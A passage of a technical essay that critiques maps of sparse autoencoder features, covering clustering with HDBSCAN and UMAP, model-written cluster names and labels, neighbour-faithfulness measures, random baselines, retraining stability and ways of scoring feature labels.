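The baking group scores 3 × (1/0.3 − 1/0.8), or 6.25, and the contracts group scores 3.75. HDBSCAN keeps a group that divides further only if its score exceeds the combined score of its parts. Here, it returns two clusters and labels the chess features as noise, although they are closer together than the contract features.

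The map's maker chooses a minimum cluster size and the value of k, but not the number of clusters. *Unsupervised Machine Learning Classification of FRB 20121102A across Distinct Active Episodes* (2026), an astronomy paper, notes that a larger minimum size usually means fewer clusters, and a stricter density requirement means more points classed as noise. A feature that falls away from a cluster after the cluster has formed still counts as a member, but with a low membership score, which the coloured dots on a map do not show.

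### Clustering before or after the projection

HDBSCAN can run on the original vectors or on the positions that UMAP gives them, and the groups will differ.

Dense regions are hard to find in the original space. If decoder vectors pointed in random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a typical pair would have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, roughly one degree from a right angle, so nearly all the vectors would be about equally far apart. Real decoder vectors are less evenly spread, but clustering will still tend to label a feature without several close neighbors as noise.

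UMAP discards absolute distances, so it can place a feature in a tight group even when the feature's nearest neighbors in the original space are far away. HDBSCAN then finds a dense region that is partly an artifact of UMAP.

Some researchers project before clustering for this reason. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) reduces the dimensions with UMAP because distances in high-dimensional spaces are so similar, then assigns remaining noise points to the nearest cluster. In *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023), which uses semiconductor manufacturing data, HDBSCAN on a two-dimensional UMAP left only 2% to 7% of points as noise. The clusters changed from run to run because UMAP's layout did. Neither paper studies SAE features, so the percentages are only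 a rough guide for feature maps.

The clusters in Anthropic's 2023 map come from running HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of three, on a ten-dimensional UMAP. The positions come from a separate two-dimensional UMAP, so members of one cluster can appear apart on the page without any error.

Clustering before the projection uses the original distances between features, but it may leave most dots grey, with no cluster label. Clustering afterwards gives nearly every dot a colour and a cluster label, including dots for features that don't closely resemble any others. The second map calls for care because it is much more pleasant to browse, and users may trust its labels too readily.

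### From labels to a cluster name

In the simplest version of the second naming step, a language model receives the labels of a cluster's members and returns a title of a few words. Feature 5,021, for example, belongs to an invented cluster of 141 features. Their labels are based on 40 passages each, about 180,000 tokens in total, but the naming model receives only the 141 short labels and returns the title "Food and cooking".

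The model names a cluster from its feature labels alone, without the passages, so it cannot detect that "bread baking" is a poor label. It also has no information about how often each feature fires, so a feature active on every page counts as much as one that fires once in a million tokens. The title does not indicate how well it fits the cluster. Even if only 80 of the 141 labels concerned food, the model might well write the same three-word title.

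Two papers keep more of the evidence when naming clusters. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the naming model several clusters at once, with the most distinctive features of each, which should make titles that would fit any of them less likely. Its clusters are of texts, but the approach would also work for features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) goes further. Its prompt contains each feature's activating text, which it calls the "gold standard", and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, rather than finished labels. One model writes the captions and forms the groups together. This is probably hard with thousands of features, because all that text has to fit into the prompt.

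### Compass points and recipes

The informal post *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, signed by Team Steer, describes running HDBSCAN directly on decoder vectors from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model. The reported settings include a minimum cluster size of three.

Most features did not end up in a cluster. In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN labelled over 90% of them as noise, leaving at most about 1,600 of the dictionary's 16,384 features in clusters. In GPT-2 Small, the clustered share peaked at about 35%, in layer 4. Team Steer had hoped that the noise group would collect useless features, such as dead ones, but Gemma's noise group was too large to be a useful filter. They say the result casts some suspicion on the clusters they did find. They also left the noise out of their maps, so the islands on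 the Gemma maps represent less than a tenth of the dictionary.

The researchers' success case is cluster 888 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, which contains 17 features: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. HDBSCAN grouped them without using any labels. The result is clean but easy to get, because the layer 0 SAE is applied to the model's input before any layer has processed it. Its features can respond to little besides the token itself, and similar words tend to have similar vectors there. The generated description of the group is also worse than the researchers' own. They recognized the cardinal directions at once, while the description begins with references to regions or areas and goes on to cultural references and localities.

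Layer 5 has better evidence that the method finds something beyond the input. One cluster there contains features for days of the week and one for "Yesterday". Another has five features for the word "side", one of which was labelled "concepts related to dominance or control" in competition or hierarchy. The group description is better because it centres on "side". It is hard to say how typical these clusters are, because the post discusses only a handful and the cluster numbers in layer 5 run to at least 1,296.

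Cluster 435 in layer 8 has eleven features. GPT-4o-mini labelled six of them as being about cooking: adding olive oil, preparing peppers and leaves, making a sesame seed pie, measuring ingredients for a dessert, baking something for a certain time, and combining ingredients until smooth. The other five labels do not mention food, but the description of the whole group is "culinary processes and ingredients related to cooking". Team Steer argue that the features' meaning becomes clear when one sees them as a cluster.

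They could be right, in which case the group name corrects five poor labels. The last column below gives an invented example of what each feature might then be responding to.

| Feature | Its own label, shortened | What it might be in a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3688 | Spatial relationships or location | "on a baking sheet" |
| 9582 | Adjustments or improvements in a setting or space | "move the rack to the middle" |
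| 10877 | Punctuation or special characters | commas in a list of ingredients |
| 18199 | A specific character or punctuation | the slash in "1/2 cup" |
| 22029 | Numerical values or data points | "350 degrees" |

Features that respond to a token only in particular contexts are common. One of Anthropic's 2023 dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts, so a feature for commas in recipes is plausible. A labelling model that uses only the marked token, and not the surrounding text, would label that feature "punctuation". The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, used only the features' decoder vectors, so the labels cannot have caused the grouping.

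Alternatively, some features in the group do something other than what its name describes. HDBSCAN builds clusters by linking neighbours, so two members need not resemble each other if a chain of other features connects them. For example, the feature for baking quantities could be linked to a general number feature, which could be linked to a punctuation feature. Some of the five may be fringe members with low scores.

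The description mentions butter, but none of the eleven labels do, so the naming model either was given activating text or added a likely ingredient. If it was given the text, it had more information than the labels contain, but text pooled from eleven features would suggest cooking even if only six of them were about cooking.

I lean towards correction for the features labelled with punctuation and numbers, because recipes are full of both. I would not guess for "adjustments or improvements".

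Testing one feature at a time on the text that activates it would show whether the cluster's name fits. For feature 10877, a tester would collect passages on which it fires, at every strength, from a large and varied sample of text. Somebody who does not know the cluster's name would mark which passages concern food. The tester would also count how often the feature fires on punctuation in passages unrelated to food. If food makes up 2% of the sample but 90% of the passages on which the feature fires, and the feature ignores most other punctuation, the cluster name is right and the label "punctuation" leaves out the important part. If the feature fires on punctuation everywhere and the share of food is close to 2%, the cluster name is wrong for this feature. The test needs weaker activations as well as the strongest ones because a general comma feature could happen to peak in lists of ingredients.

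Team Steer propose steering a model away from a topic by steering away from every feature in the topic's cluster. If feature 22029 responds to numbers in general, a model steered away from cooking this way might also get worse at arithmetic.

### Google's map of 16,384 features

Hussein and colleagues published a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features in October 2025, as part of Google's Explorables series. They colour the features by hierarchical clustering, with no category for noise, and a language model wrote the cluster labels. Readers can hover over a dot for its label or search for a topic.

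Hussein and colleagues do not state which vectors they gave to UMAP, which layer the features come from or where they cut the clustering tree. They describe labelling the features before mapping them, which fits a map of label embeddings but does not rule out a map of decoder vectors. So a reader who finds a large region for programming cannot tell whether its features have similar effects on the model or only have labels that mention code.

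They infer from the many features for programming and code that the training data probably contained a lot of code. Some evidence supports a link between training data and features. *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, an online summary of the work by Templeton and colleagues, describes how the researchers presented the model with a concept, such as the physicist Richard Feynman, and had a person judge whether the labels of the five most active features matched it. The rarer the concept was in the training data, the less likely the SAE was to have a feature for it.

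That finding concerns whether a topic gets any feature at all. It is harder to infer the amount of data on a topic from its number of features, because that number depends on the width of the SAE, as the base64 features showed. It may also depend on how varied the topic is. Code has brackets, indentation and keywords that behave differently in each language, so an SAE might need many features to reconstruct it even if code were a small part of the text.

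The SAE also has its own training data, and the mix may differ from the model's. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of the features in their 131,000-feature SAE fired no more than 200 times on one sample of text. On a sample closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 15%. An SAE evidently fits the text it was trained on, at least when it is large.

To test the inference, one could train two SAEs on the same language model, using text with 5% code for one and 20% for the other, and count the features that fire mainly on code. If the second SAE has far more of them, the map largely reflects the SAE's training text and is weaker evidence about the language model's. The count should use activations rather than cluster labels, because a cluster called "programming" could contain general punctuation features, just as cluster 435 may. Until somebody runs this test, the inference is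 plausible as a rough guess that code was common in the language model's training text, but it can't support an estimate of how common.

### Labels from decoder vectors

Another approach obtains a label from the feature's vector, without using the passages. In 2024, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried having a model label its own features. As Paulo and colleagues describe the method, the researchers prompt the model to explain what a placeholder token means and insert the feature into the model's activations at that token. Two methods from 2026 use a specially trained model instead.

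In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) used an activation verbaliser, a language model that Anthropic had trained to describe activations in words. A partner model turns the words back into an activation, so that the two can be trained together. The verbaliser is meant to describe the model's whole state at a token, but Lin and Chanin gave it single SAE vectors. Some of the descriptions were passable and matched the feature's top-activating texts. They don't know why this sometimes works, and they call the experiment "super unscientific". They also warn that verbalisers can confabulate, which is a serious problem when a label comes with no examples to check it against.

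Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a model for the task. They give it a fixed request for an explanation, and at one layer they add the feature's decoder vector to the activations of certain tokens in the prompt:

h′ = h + α · n · v

where h is a token's activation vector, v is the decoder vector scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens, and α sets the strength, usually 0.2. Only the layers after that point are trained. They learn to turn the altered activations into a label, using thousands of existing labels from Neuronpedia as the answers. A similar system, SAEExplainer, appeared at about the same time.

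A language model judged whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's for features the verbaliser had not seen in training. When the verbaliser was trained on 12,000 labels, agreement was as follows.

| Model | Agreement at an early layer | Agreement at a late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% (layer 7) | 3.9% (layer 22) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% (layer 9) | 11.2% (layer 29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% (layer 16) | 24.5% (layer 53) |

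With 48,000 training labels, the largest model reached 52.3% agreement at layer 16, up from 1.6% before training. So the decoder vector contains information about what a feature responds to, and a model can learn to extract some of it. But the test features had been filtered for coherent examples and specific, well-supported labels, so agreement may be lower on ordinary features.

Meng and colleagues call labels based on examples superficial because they describe what the examples have in common, not what the feature represents. But they train their own verbaliser on labels of this kind. Feature 5,021 would pass their filter easily, because its top examples are coherent and the label "bread baking" is specific and fits all of them. A verbaliser trained on many such cases would learn to describe a feature's strongest use rather than its full range. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the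 verbaliser may inherit errors from its training labels, and that agreement with those labels does not establish correctness.

The verbaliser can still improve on an individual label. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser produced "forever", which was always the feature's most strongly activating token. This is one of a few cases that Meng and colleagues selected, so it shows that improvement is possible but not how often it happens.

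They also injected two decoder vectors at once. Combining a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee produced the label "love of coffee". In principle, the same technique could name a whole cluster from the average of its members' vectors, without first labeling each feature. The coffee example suggests a risk, though, because its label describes a combined concept that neither feature represents on its own.

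On a map made from decoder vectors, a verbaliser's labels would have a further drawback, because the verbaliser works from the same vector that determines a dot's position. Two features with nearly identical decoder vectors would probably get similar labels even if they fire on quite different text, as the base64 features for letters and digits do. If GPT-4o-mini writes the labels from passages instead, related labels on neighbouring dots are some evidence that the map groups similar features, because the labels and positions come from different sources.

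## Measurements of whether distance on the map reflects the features

Comparing each feature's neighbours on the map with its neighbours in the original space is a more direct test of the map's accuracy than checking whether neighbouring dots have related labels.

### Neighbours kept, invented and lost

The simplest measure is neighbour recall. It is the share of a feature's k nearest neighbours in the original space that are also among its k nearest on the map, averaged over all features.

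Recall treats all misses alike. A neighbour that slips from 15th place to 16th counts the same as one that ends up on the far side of the map. Poorna and Cicerone (2026), in *ScaleMAP*, therefore use two further measures that take the size of each error into account. Trustworthiness falls when the map introduces false neighbours, and continuity falls when it loses true ones:

trustworthiness = 1 − c · Σ (r − k), summed over all false neighbours

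continuity = 1 − c · Σ (s − k), summed over all lost neighbours

c = 2/(nk(2n − 3k − 1))

Here n is the number of features, r is a false neighbour's rank by distance in the original space (1 for the nearest), and s is a lost neighbour's rank on the map. The constant c keeps both scores between 0 and 1.

Suppose that seven features, one for each day of the week, lie evenly spaced around a ring, so that each day's two nearest neighbours are the day before and the day after. A map cuts the ring between Sunday and Monday and lays the days out in a straight line. With k = 2, Tuesday to Saturday keep both neighbours. Monday's nearest neighbours are now Tuesday and Wednesday, and Sunday's are Friday and Saturday, so each keeps one of its original two. Average recall is (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/7, or 0.86.

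For this example, c is 1/49. Sunday is the farthest of the other six days from Monday on the map, so it has rank 6 and adds 4 to the sum. Monday likewise adds 4 for Sunday, so continuity is 1 − 8/49, or 0.84. The false neighbours add smaller penalties. On the ring, Wednesday ties with Saturday for third and fourth place from Monday, so it has an average rank of 3.5 and adds 1.5. Friday adds the same for Sunday, so trustworthiness is 1 − 3/49, or 0.94. Days that are close together on the map are also fairly close on the ring, but the map doesn't show that Monday follows Sunday.

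On a large map, trustworthiness can be very high even when recall is very low. Suppose a map has 16,384 features, k = 15, and all 15 of every feature's neighbours on the map are false, each ranking 515th in the original space. Recall is zero, but trustworthiness is 1 − 1,000/32,722, or 0.97. The high score is reasonable because a feature ranked 515th is still among the nearest 4%, so the map has put each feature in roughly the right region, though with none of its true nearest neighbours.

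Poorna and Cicerone measured UMAP's recall on seven datasets, none of them SAE features. With k = 15, it kept 76.5% of the true neighbours in a small set of object photographs, but only 11.9% in a large set of handwritten digits and 11.7% in data on immune cells. They also tested whether dense regions of the map are dense in the original space. Density on the map explained none of the variation in original density for the digits, and at most 20% for the other datasets, as expected from a method that gives every point its own scale. Their modified version of UMAP raised the figure for the digits to 66%, with recall at 12.9%, so map-makers could use it if they want a cluster's size to reflect how spread out its points were originally.

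### What random vectors would look like

High recall also doesn't guarantee that neighbours on the map are similar, because a feature's nearest neighbours in the original space may not be similar to it. Comparison with random vectors gives a rough idea of how close a neighbour has to be to count as meaningfully similar.

If 16,384 vectors point in random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or about 0.021. Because each vector has 16,383 others around it, its nearest neighbour is about four standard deviations above that average, with a cosine of 0.08 to 0.09. The fifteenth-nearest has a cosine of about 0.065. These two neighbours are 85 and 86 degrees away from the vector, while a typical pair is 90 degrees apart.

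UMAP discards absolute distances, so it links a random vector to its nearest neighbours even when they are almost perpendicular to it. The links from a random vector to its fifteen neighbours get the same total weight as those from a feature to fifteen near-duplicates. Both end up with other dots beside them on the map, and a reader cannot tell from it that the random vector and its neighbours are almost perpendicular.

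It is less clear how often random vectors also produce visible clusters. McInnes and colleagues warn in *UMAP* that the method can find structure in noise, although the problem shrinks as the sample grows. In *Tree-SNE* (2020), the older method t-SNE made 5,000 points scattered at random on a plane in a 100-dimensional space look clumped. However, UMAP produced a shapeless cloud from the decoder vectors of the single-cell models in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*. Clearly separated clusters on a large map are therefore better evidence of real structure than the closeness of two dots inside a cloud.

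The single-cell study also shows why an average is a poor substitute for a baseline. For one of the two models, which has 1,152 dimensions, the average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was 0.033 to 0.040 depending on the layer, compared with about 0.024 for random vectors. The features are a little more alike than chance on average, but the average covers millions of pairs that no reader of a map would compare. The few closest pairs matter for a map, and they could be near-duplicates or nearly perpendicular without changing the average much.

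The map's maker can easily provide a baseline by replacing the decoder vectors with random ones, running UMAP with the same settings, and publishing the two pictures side by side, along with the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour for both. Yan and colleagues criticise UMAP for distorting neighbourhoods, but the main text of their paper gives neither a random baseline nor a faithfulness score. Marcílio-Jr and Eler support their map with a use case. The most thorough comparison with chance is of the decoder vectors themselves, not a map of them.

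### Do features that fire together point the same way?

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether features that fire in the same texts also have similar decoder vectors. They took a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and counted how often each pair of features fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They then sorted the features into groups, which they call lobes, from these counts alone. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the English lobe split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

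They then compared the lobes with the decoder vectors in two ways. First, they regrouped the features by cosine similarity and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the level with shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. It did better than a classifier trained on random vectors by 74 standard deviations.

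These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,384 features, even a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. The result is also coarse, because it concerns two or three lobes with thousands of features each and counts two features as firing together if both fire anywhere in the same 256 tokens. It supports the belief that a large region of a decoder map is about code, but it is almost no evidence about whether two adjacent dots inside that region respond to similar text.

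Both tests use the full decoder vectors, while the paper's picture of coloured lobes is a t-SNE projection of those vectors. One could test the picture by giving the classifier only the two map coordinates and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

Li and colleagues also found that the cloud of decoder vectors varies much more along some directions than others, especially in the middle layers. Evenly scattered random vectors are therefore a rather easy baseline to beat, since any cloud stretched in this way would differ from them. A fairer baseline is a random cloud with the same stretch. Li and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, based on the distance to each feature's k-th nearest neighbour, and still concluded that the features are strongly clustered.

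They had less success finding finer structure. They looked for parallelograms, which four vectors form if, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Among SAE features, they found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's activations for known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and found that differences in word length distorted the parallelograms. "Switzerland", for instance, is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern". After they projected the data onto directions chosen to separate the types of word pair, the parallelograms became much cleaner.

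That success should be discounted somewhat because the method chooses its directions using the known groups, which would make even noisy groups look tidier. A better test would use word pairs that weren't used to choose the directions. The cleaner shapes were also in activations, so they don't overturn the disappointing result for SAE features. But the word-length problem probably applies to feature maps too. If the original distances partly reflect something like word length, a perfectly faithful map will reproduce that, and no faithfulness score will reveal it.

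### Small groups that work together

In a project from a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for much smaller groups of features that fire on the same token. They compared pairs of features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. If a narrow feature fires on a tenth of a broad feature's tokens and nowhere else, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1, although their masked cosine similarity can be 1. One co-activation map of an SAE could therefore group these features together while another, using a different measure, separates them.

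One group of features, from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One feature fires every time, and others distinguish "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature in "many of", but weaker in "almost all of". The group represents these quantities by combining features in different proportions, which a map with one dot per feature cannot show.

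Another group, from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, has eight features for the days of the week. Seven respond to one day each. Clarke and colleagues found that when the eighth fires alongside another day's feature, it marks a day name with no space in front of it. Its strongest examples, however, make it look like a second Tuesday feature. On a map, it would appear as a redundant dot labelled "Tuesday", and its neighbours would give no reason to doubt the label.

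Direction and co-activation disagree for some number features in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. One group of features there covers the number words from "two" to "ten". To see what was missing, a probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained to find the direction in the model's activations that best picks out number words. The feature for "one" was closest to that direction, but it was not in the group because it rarely fires together with the others. A map of decoder vectors would probably put "one" near the other numbers and a co-activation map would put it somewhere else, without either map being wrong.

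It is hard to say how common such groups are, because Clarke and colleagues searched groups of five to seven features in Gemma-2-2B for cases they could interpret, so their examples are the clearest ones. The groups got smaller and rarer as the SAEs got wider, which suggests that they matter less on maps of very wide SAEs.

### Overlapping balls instead of positions

Yan and colleagues avoid some of the distortion by drawing a graph. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, shows an ordinary UMAP next to a graph made by ball mapper, a method that uses distances in the original space. The method draws a ball of fixed radius around one feature, then around another feature not yet in a ball, and continues until every feature is in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node of the graph, and two nodes are connected if their balls share a feature.

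Suppose features for jam and honey are 0.3 apart, honey and bees are 0.3 apart, and jam and bees are 0.5 apart. With a radius of 0.35, a ball around jam contains jam and honey, and a ball around bees contains bees and honey. The graph has two nodes, connected because both contain honey. UMAP would have to place honey closer to the foods or to the insects, but the graph can include it in both groups.

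The graph depends on arbitrary choices of starting feature and ball radius. If the method had started with honey, one ball would have covered all three features, producing a single node. By default, the tool shrinks the radius until no node has more than five features. Users can also choose a layout that places each node at the average UMAP position of its members. In that layout, the connections still reflect the original distances, but the gaps between nodes are as unreliable as those on the UMAP.

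Yan and colleagues used about 65,000 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with lists of everyday concepts and academic subjects. One ball contained the two neighbouring features about music albums that UMAP separates, along with a third. A single example can't show how often UMAP separates nearest neighbours, which the tool could have measured for every pair.

The two views also differed on a larger pattern. On the UMAPs of everyday concepts, the features form one dense mass in early layers, two main clusters in the middle layers, and a more integrated structure in late ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model first learns general representations, then specialises them, and then combines them. But the ball mapper graph has many small clusters in the middle layers where UMAP has two. I would not put much weight on their explanation, because the pattern it is based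 on depends on which view one uses.

Their finding that food and electronics features are better separated at layer 25 than at layer 0 is more reliable because it appears in both views, but it is still a judgement by eye. A number would be more convincing, such as the average cosine similarity within each topic minus the average between the topics, calculated at every layer.

The labels also affect this result, even though the positions come from the features' vectors, because the tool selects features by comparing their labels with each concept. By default, it keeps those with a similarity above 0.5. It would select feature 5,021, the invented feature that responds to materials setting, as a food feature because its label is "bread baking", and it would miss a real food feature labeled "punctuation". If labels are less accurate in early layers than in late ones, the early "food" and "electronics"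 groups would contain more features that belong to neither, which alone would make the groups look mixed. Checking perhaps 100 selected features, half from each layer, against their activating text would show whether inaccurate labels explain much of the difference.

Some odd neighbours on the map are also close in the original space, so they are not projection errors. For example, when Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", they consistently found features related to Fox News, and the nearest neighbour in the same ball was "wolf". This is presumably because the model's representation of the channel retains some information about the animal. A map with perfect recall would still place these features next to each other.

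### Training the autoencoder again

The measures so far are computed for a fixed dictionary. But an SAE starts training from random numbers, so a different random seed produces a different dictionary and different dots on the map.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as they trained more SAEs. With nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match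 in any of the other eight.

Smaller SAE dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match for an SAE with 15 features, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives figures for three dictionary sizes.

| Source | Features in the SAE | Matched under another seed |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
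| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows use different models and slightly different matching rules, so the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. The SAEs also differ in how many features can fire per token, as well as in width. The limit was 64 for the SAE with 32,768 features in the fourth row and 32 for the two smaller ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that raising this limit lowers the overlap by itself.

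In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs on the same data to estimate how often each feature reappears. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and as unstable if at most 5% did. In SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 56.3% of features were stable, 1.3% were unstable, and the remaining 42.4% fell in between. This is more encouraging than the results of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the encoder vectors did not have to match. A cosine of 0.7 also allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a feature counted as reappearing may still fire on noticeably different text.

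Gerasimov and colleagues trained those SAEs themselves. No such figure is available from the published Gemma Scope collection, which several of the maps use. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. If a pattern turns up in several Gemma Scope SAEs, part of the agreement could come from that shared seed.

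Unstable features can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose found one that had no good counterpart under the other seed, but its label, about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, predicted its activations well. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features come from a region of the space that every SAE finds but divides up differently. For example, two sets of four perpendicular axes can describe the same four-dimensional space even if no axis in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any axis in the other. Under the 0.7 rule, none of the four axes in the first set would count as reappearing in the second.

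Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace. The artificial data show that the mechanism can produce instability, and the overlap in GPT-2 is consistent with it, but they accept that instability in real models may have other causes.

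A region of a map may therefore be more reproducible than the dots in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that broad semantic clusters may stay more consistent than individual features. That is plausible, but a shared subspace is not the same as a shared cluster on a plane. Testing this would require training several SAEs, drawing a map of each, and checking whether the same regions appear with roughly the same share of the dots.

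Labels help to identify the dots that deserve more suspicion, which are those for unstable features, the ones that tend not to reappear after retraining. Among GPT-2 features whose labels predicted their activations reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Labels for stable features more often mentioned phrases and constructions. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the label alone 88% of the time. A patch of features for words beginning with "Tro" or "wr" is therefore unlikely to reappear after retraining. A user loses little by ignoring it, because removing unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

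Measuring stability also reveals a failure that good labels can hide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, almost no features were stable, yet some labels still predicted their features' activations very well. Individual dots on a map of that dictionary could therefore look well labeled.

### The map as a source of hypotheses

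Many of these problems matter less if people use a map only to get ideas. Yan and colleagues present their tool as an aid to hypothesis-driven analysis, which is a reasonable defence. Someone who notices two features side by side can check in a few minutes whether they are false neighbours, by computing the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, seeing whether it is well above the 0.08 or 0.09 expected by chance, and reading some text on which both fire.

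Defenders of the maps concede that the picture is not itself evidence. A claim about the model based on a map's shape, such as the claim that representations specialise and then recombine, should not be believed until it has also been established in the original space.

Checking nearby dots also works much better for false neighbours than for lost ones. If UMAP keeps 12% of the 15 nearest neighbours of an SAE feature, as it did for handwritten digits, a user who checks the 15 closest dots will find about two of the true neighbours. She will correctly reject the false ones but miss the other 13 true ones, which matter to somebody who wants to suppress every feature related to a dangerous topic. Listing the nearest features by cosine similarity next to the map fixes this, though users would then rely mostly on the list to find neighbours and on the map for an overview.

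Checking only the most striking clusters also makes a map seem more reliable than it is. A map with thousands of dots will contain some striking groups, and people are likely to remember the ones that made sense. To estimate how far to trust a particular map, one could draw 200 pairs of neighbouring dots at random and look up the cosine similarity between the features in each pair. If 60 of the pairs are no more similar than nearest neighbours among random vectors, then roughly 30% of the neighbouring pairs on that map do not reflect a real similarity between features.

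## Tests of whether a label predicts when a feature fires

A label such as "cooking" implies that the feature fires on texts about cooking and stays at zero on other texts. To test this, researchers show the label and some texts, but not the activation values, to a language model called the judge. The judge predicts where the feature fires, and the researchers score how closely its predictions match the real values. The score depends on the label, the choice of texts, and how well the judge applies the label. Each of the last two can change the score by tens of points.

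### Three ways to score a label

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to test labels for single neurons. The judge uses the label to predict an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Suppose that in "Add olive oil and salt" a feature fires at 6 on "olive", at 10 on "oil" and at zero on the other three words. A judge given the label "olive oil" might predict 10 for both of those words and zero for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.95. If the label were "cooking", the judge might predict 5 for every word except "and", and the correlation would be 0.39.

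Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few of the passages where a feature fires most strongly, plus some random ones. Paulo and colleagues also think simulation measures the wrong thing. A typical SAE feature fires in less than 0.01% of contexts, so they consider predicting whether it fires more important than predicting how strongly. They treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier and propose four ways to test it that take less compute, including detection and fuzzing.

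In detection, the judge reads whole texts and decides which ones make the feature fire. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the feature fires on them. If the correct answer is yes for half the examples, guessing scores 50% on either test.

Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on commas in recipes. If its label is "punctuation", a judge will do well at fuzzing, because it accepts marked commas and rejects marked words, but badly at detection, because nearly every text contains punctuation. With the label "recipes", the judge will do well at detection but will have little basis for telling which tokens in a recipe the feature fires on. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests, since a label with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score probably names the right token but leaves out the context. Neither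 test measures how strongly the feature fires.

### Easy and close negatives

Suppose a feature fires only on olive oil but has the label "cooking". A tester collects 100 texts on which it fires and 100 random texts on which it doesn't. The judge accepts all the firing texts and two random texts that are about food. It is right about 198 of the 200 texts, so the label scores 99%. The tester then replaces the random texts with 100 cooking texts that don't mention olive oil. The judge accepts 95 of them, so it is right about only 105 of the 200 texts and the same label scores 52.5%.

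Even the 99% overstates how well the label would predict firing in ordinary use, because half the texts in the test make the feature fire and hardly any ordinary texts do. If olive oil comes up in one text in 10,000, a million texts contain 100 that make the feature fire. A judge who accepts 2% of the rest as fitting the label will pick out about 20,000 of them, so only about one in 200 of the accepted texts would activate the feature.

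Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automated labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They search for close negatives, sentences that do not activate the feature but resemble ones that do, and report that these are better at proving labels wrong. They also give each label a structured format with separate components, so a feature that fires on "plant" in both the botanical and the industrial sense could have a component for each. The labelling model refines each label step by step along a tree of alternatives. They report that the structured format and the stepwise refinement both improve the labels.

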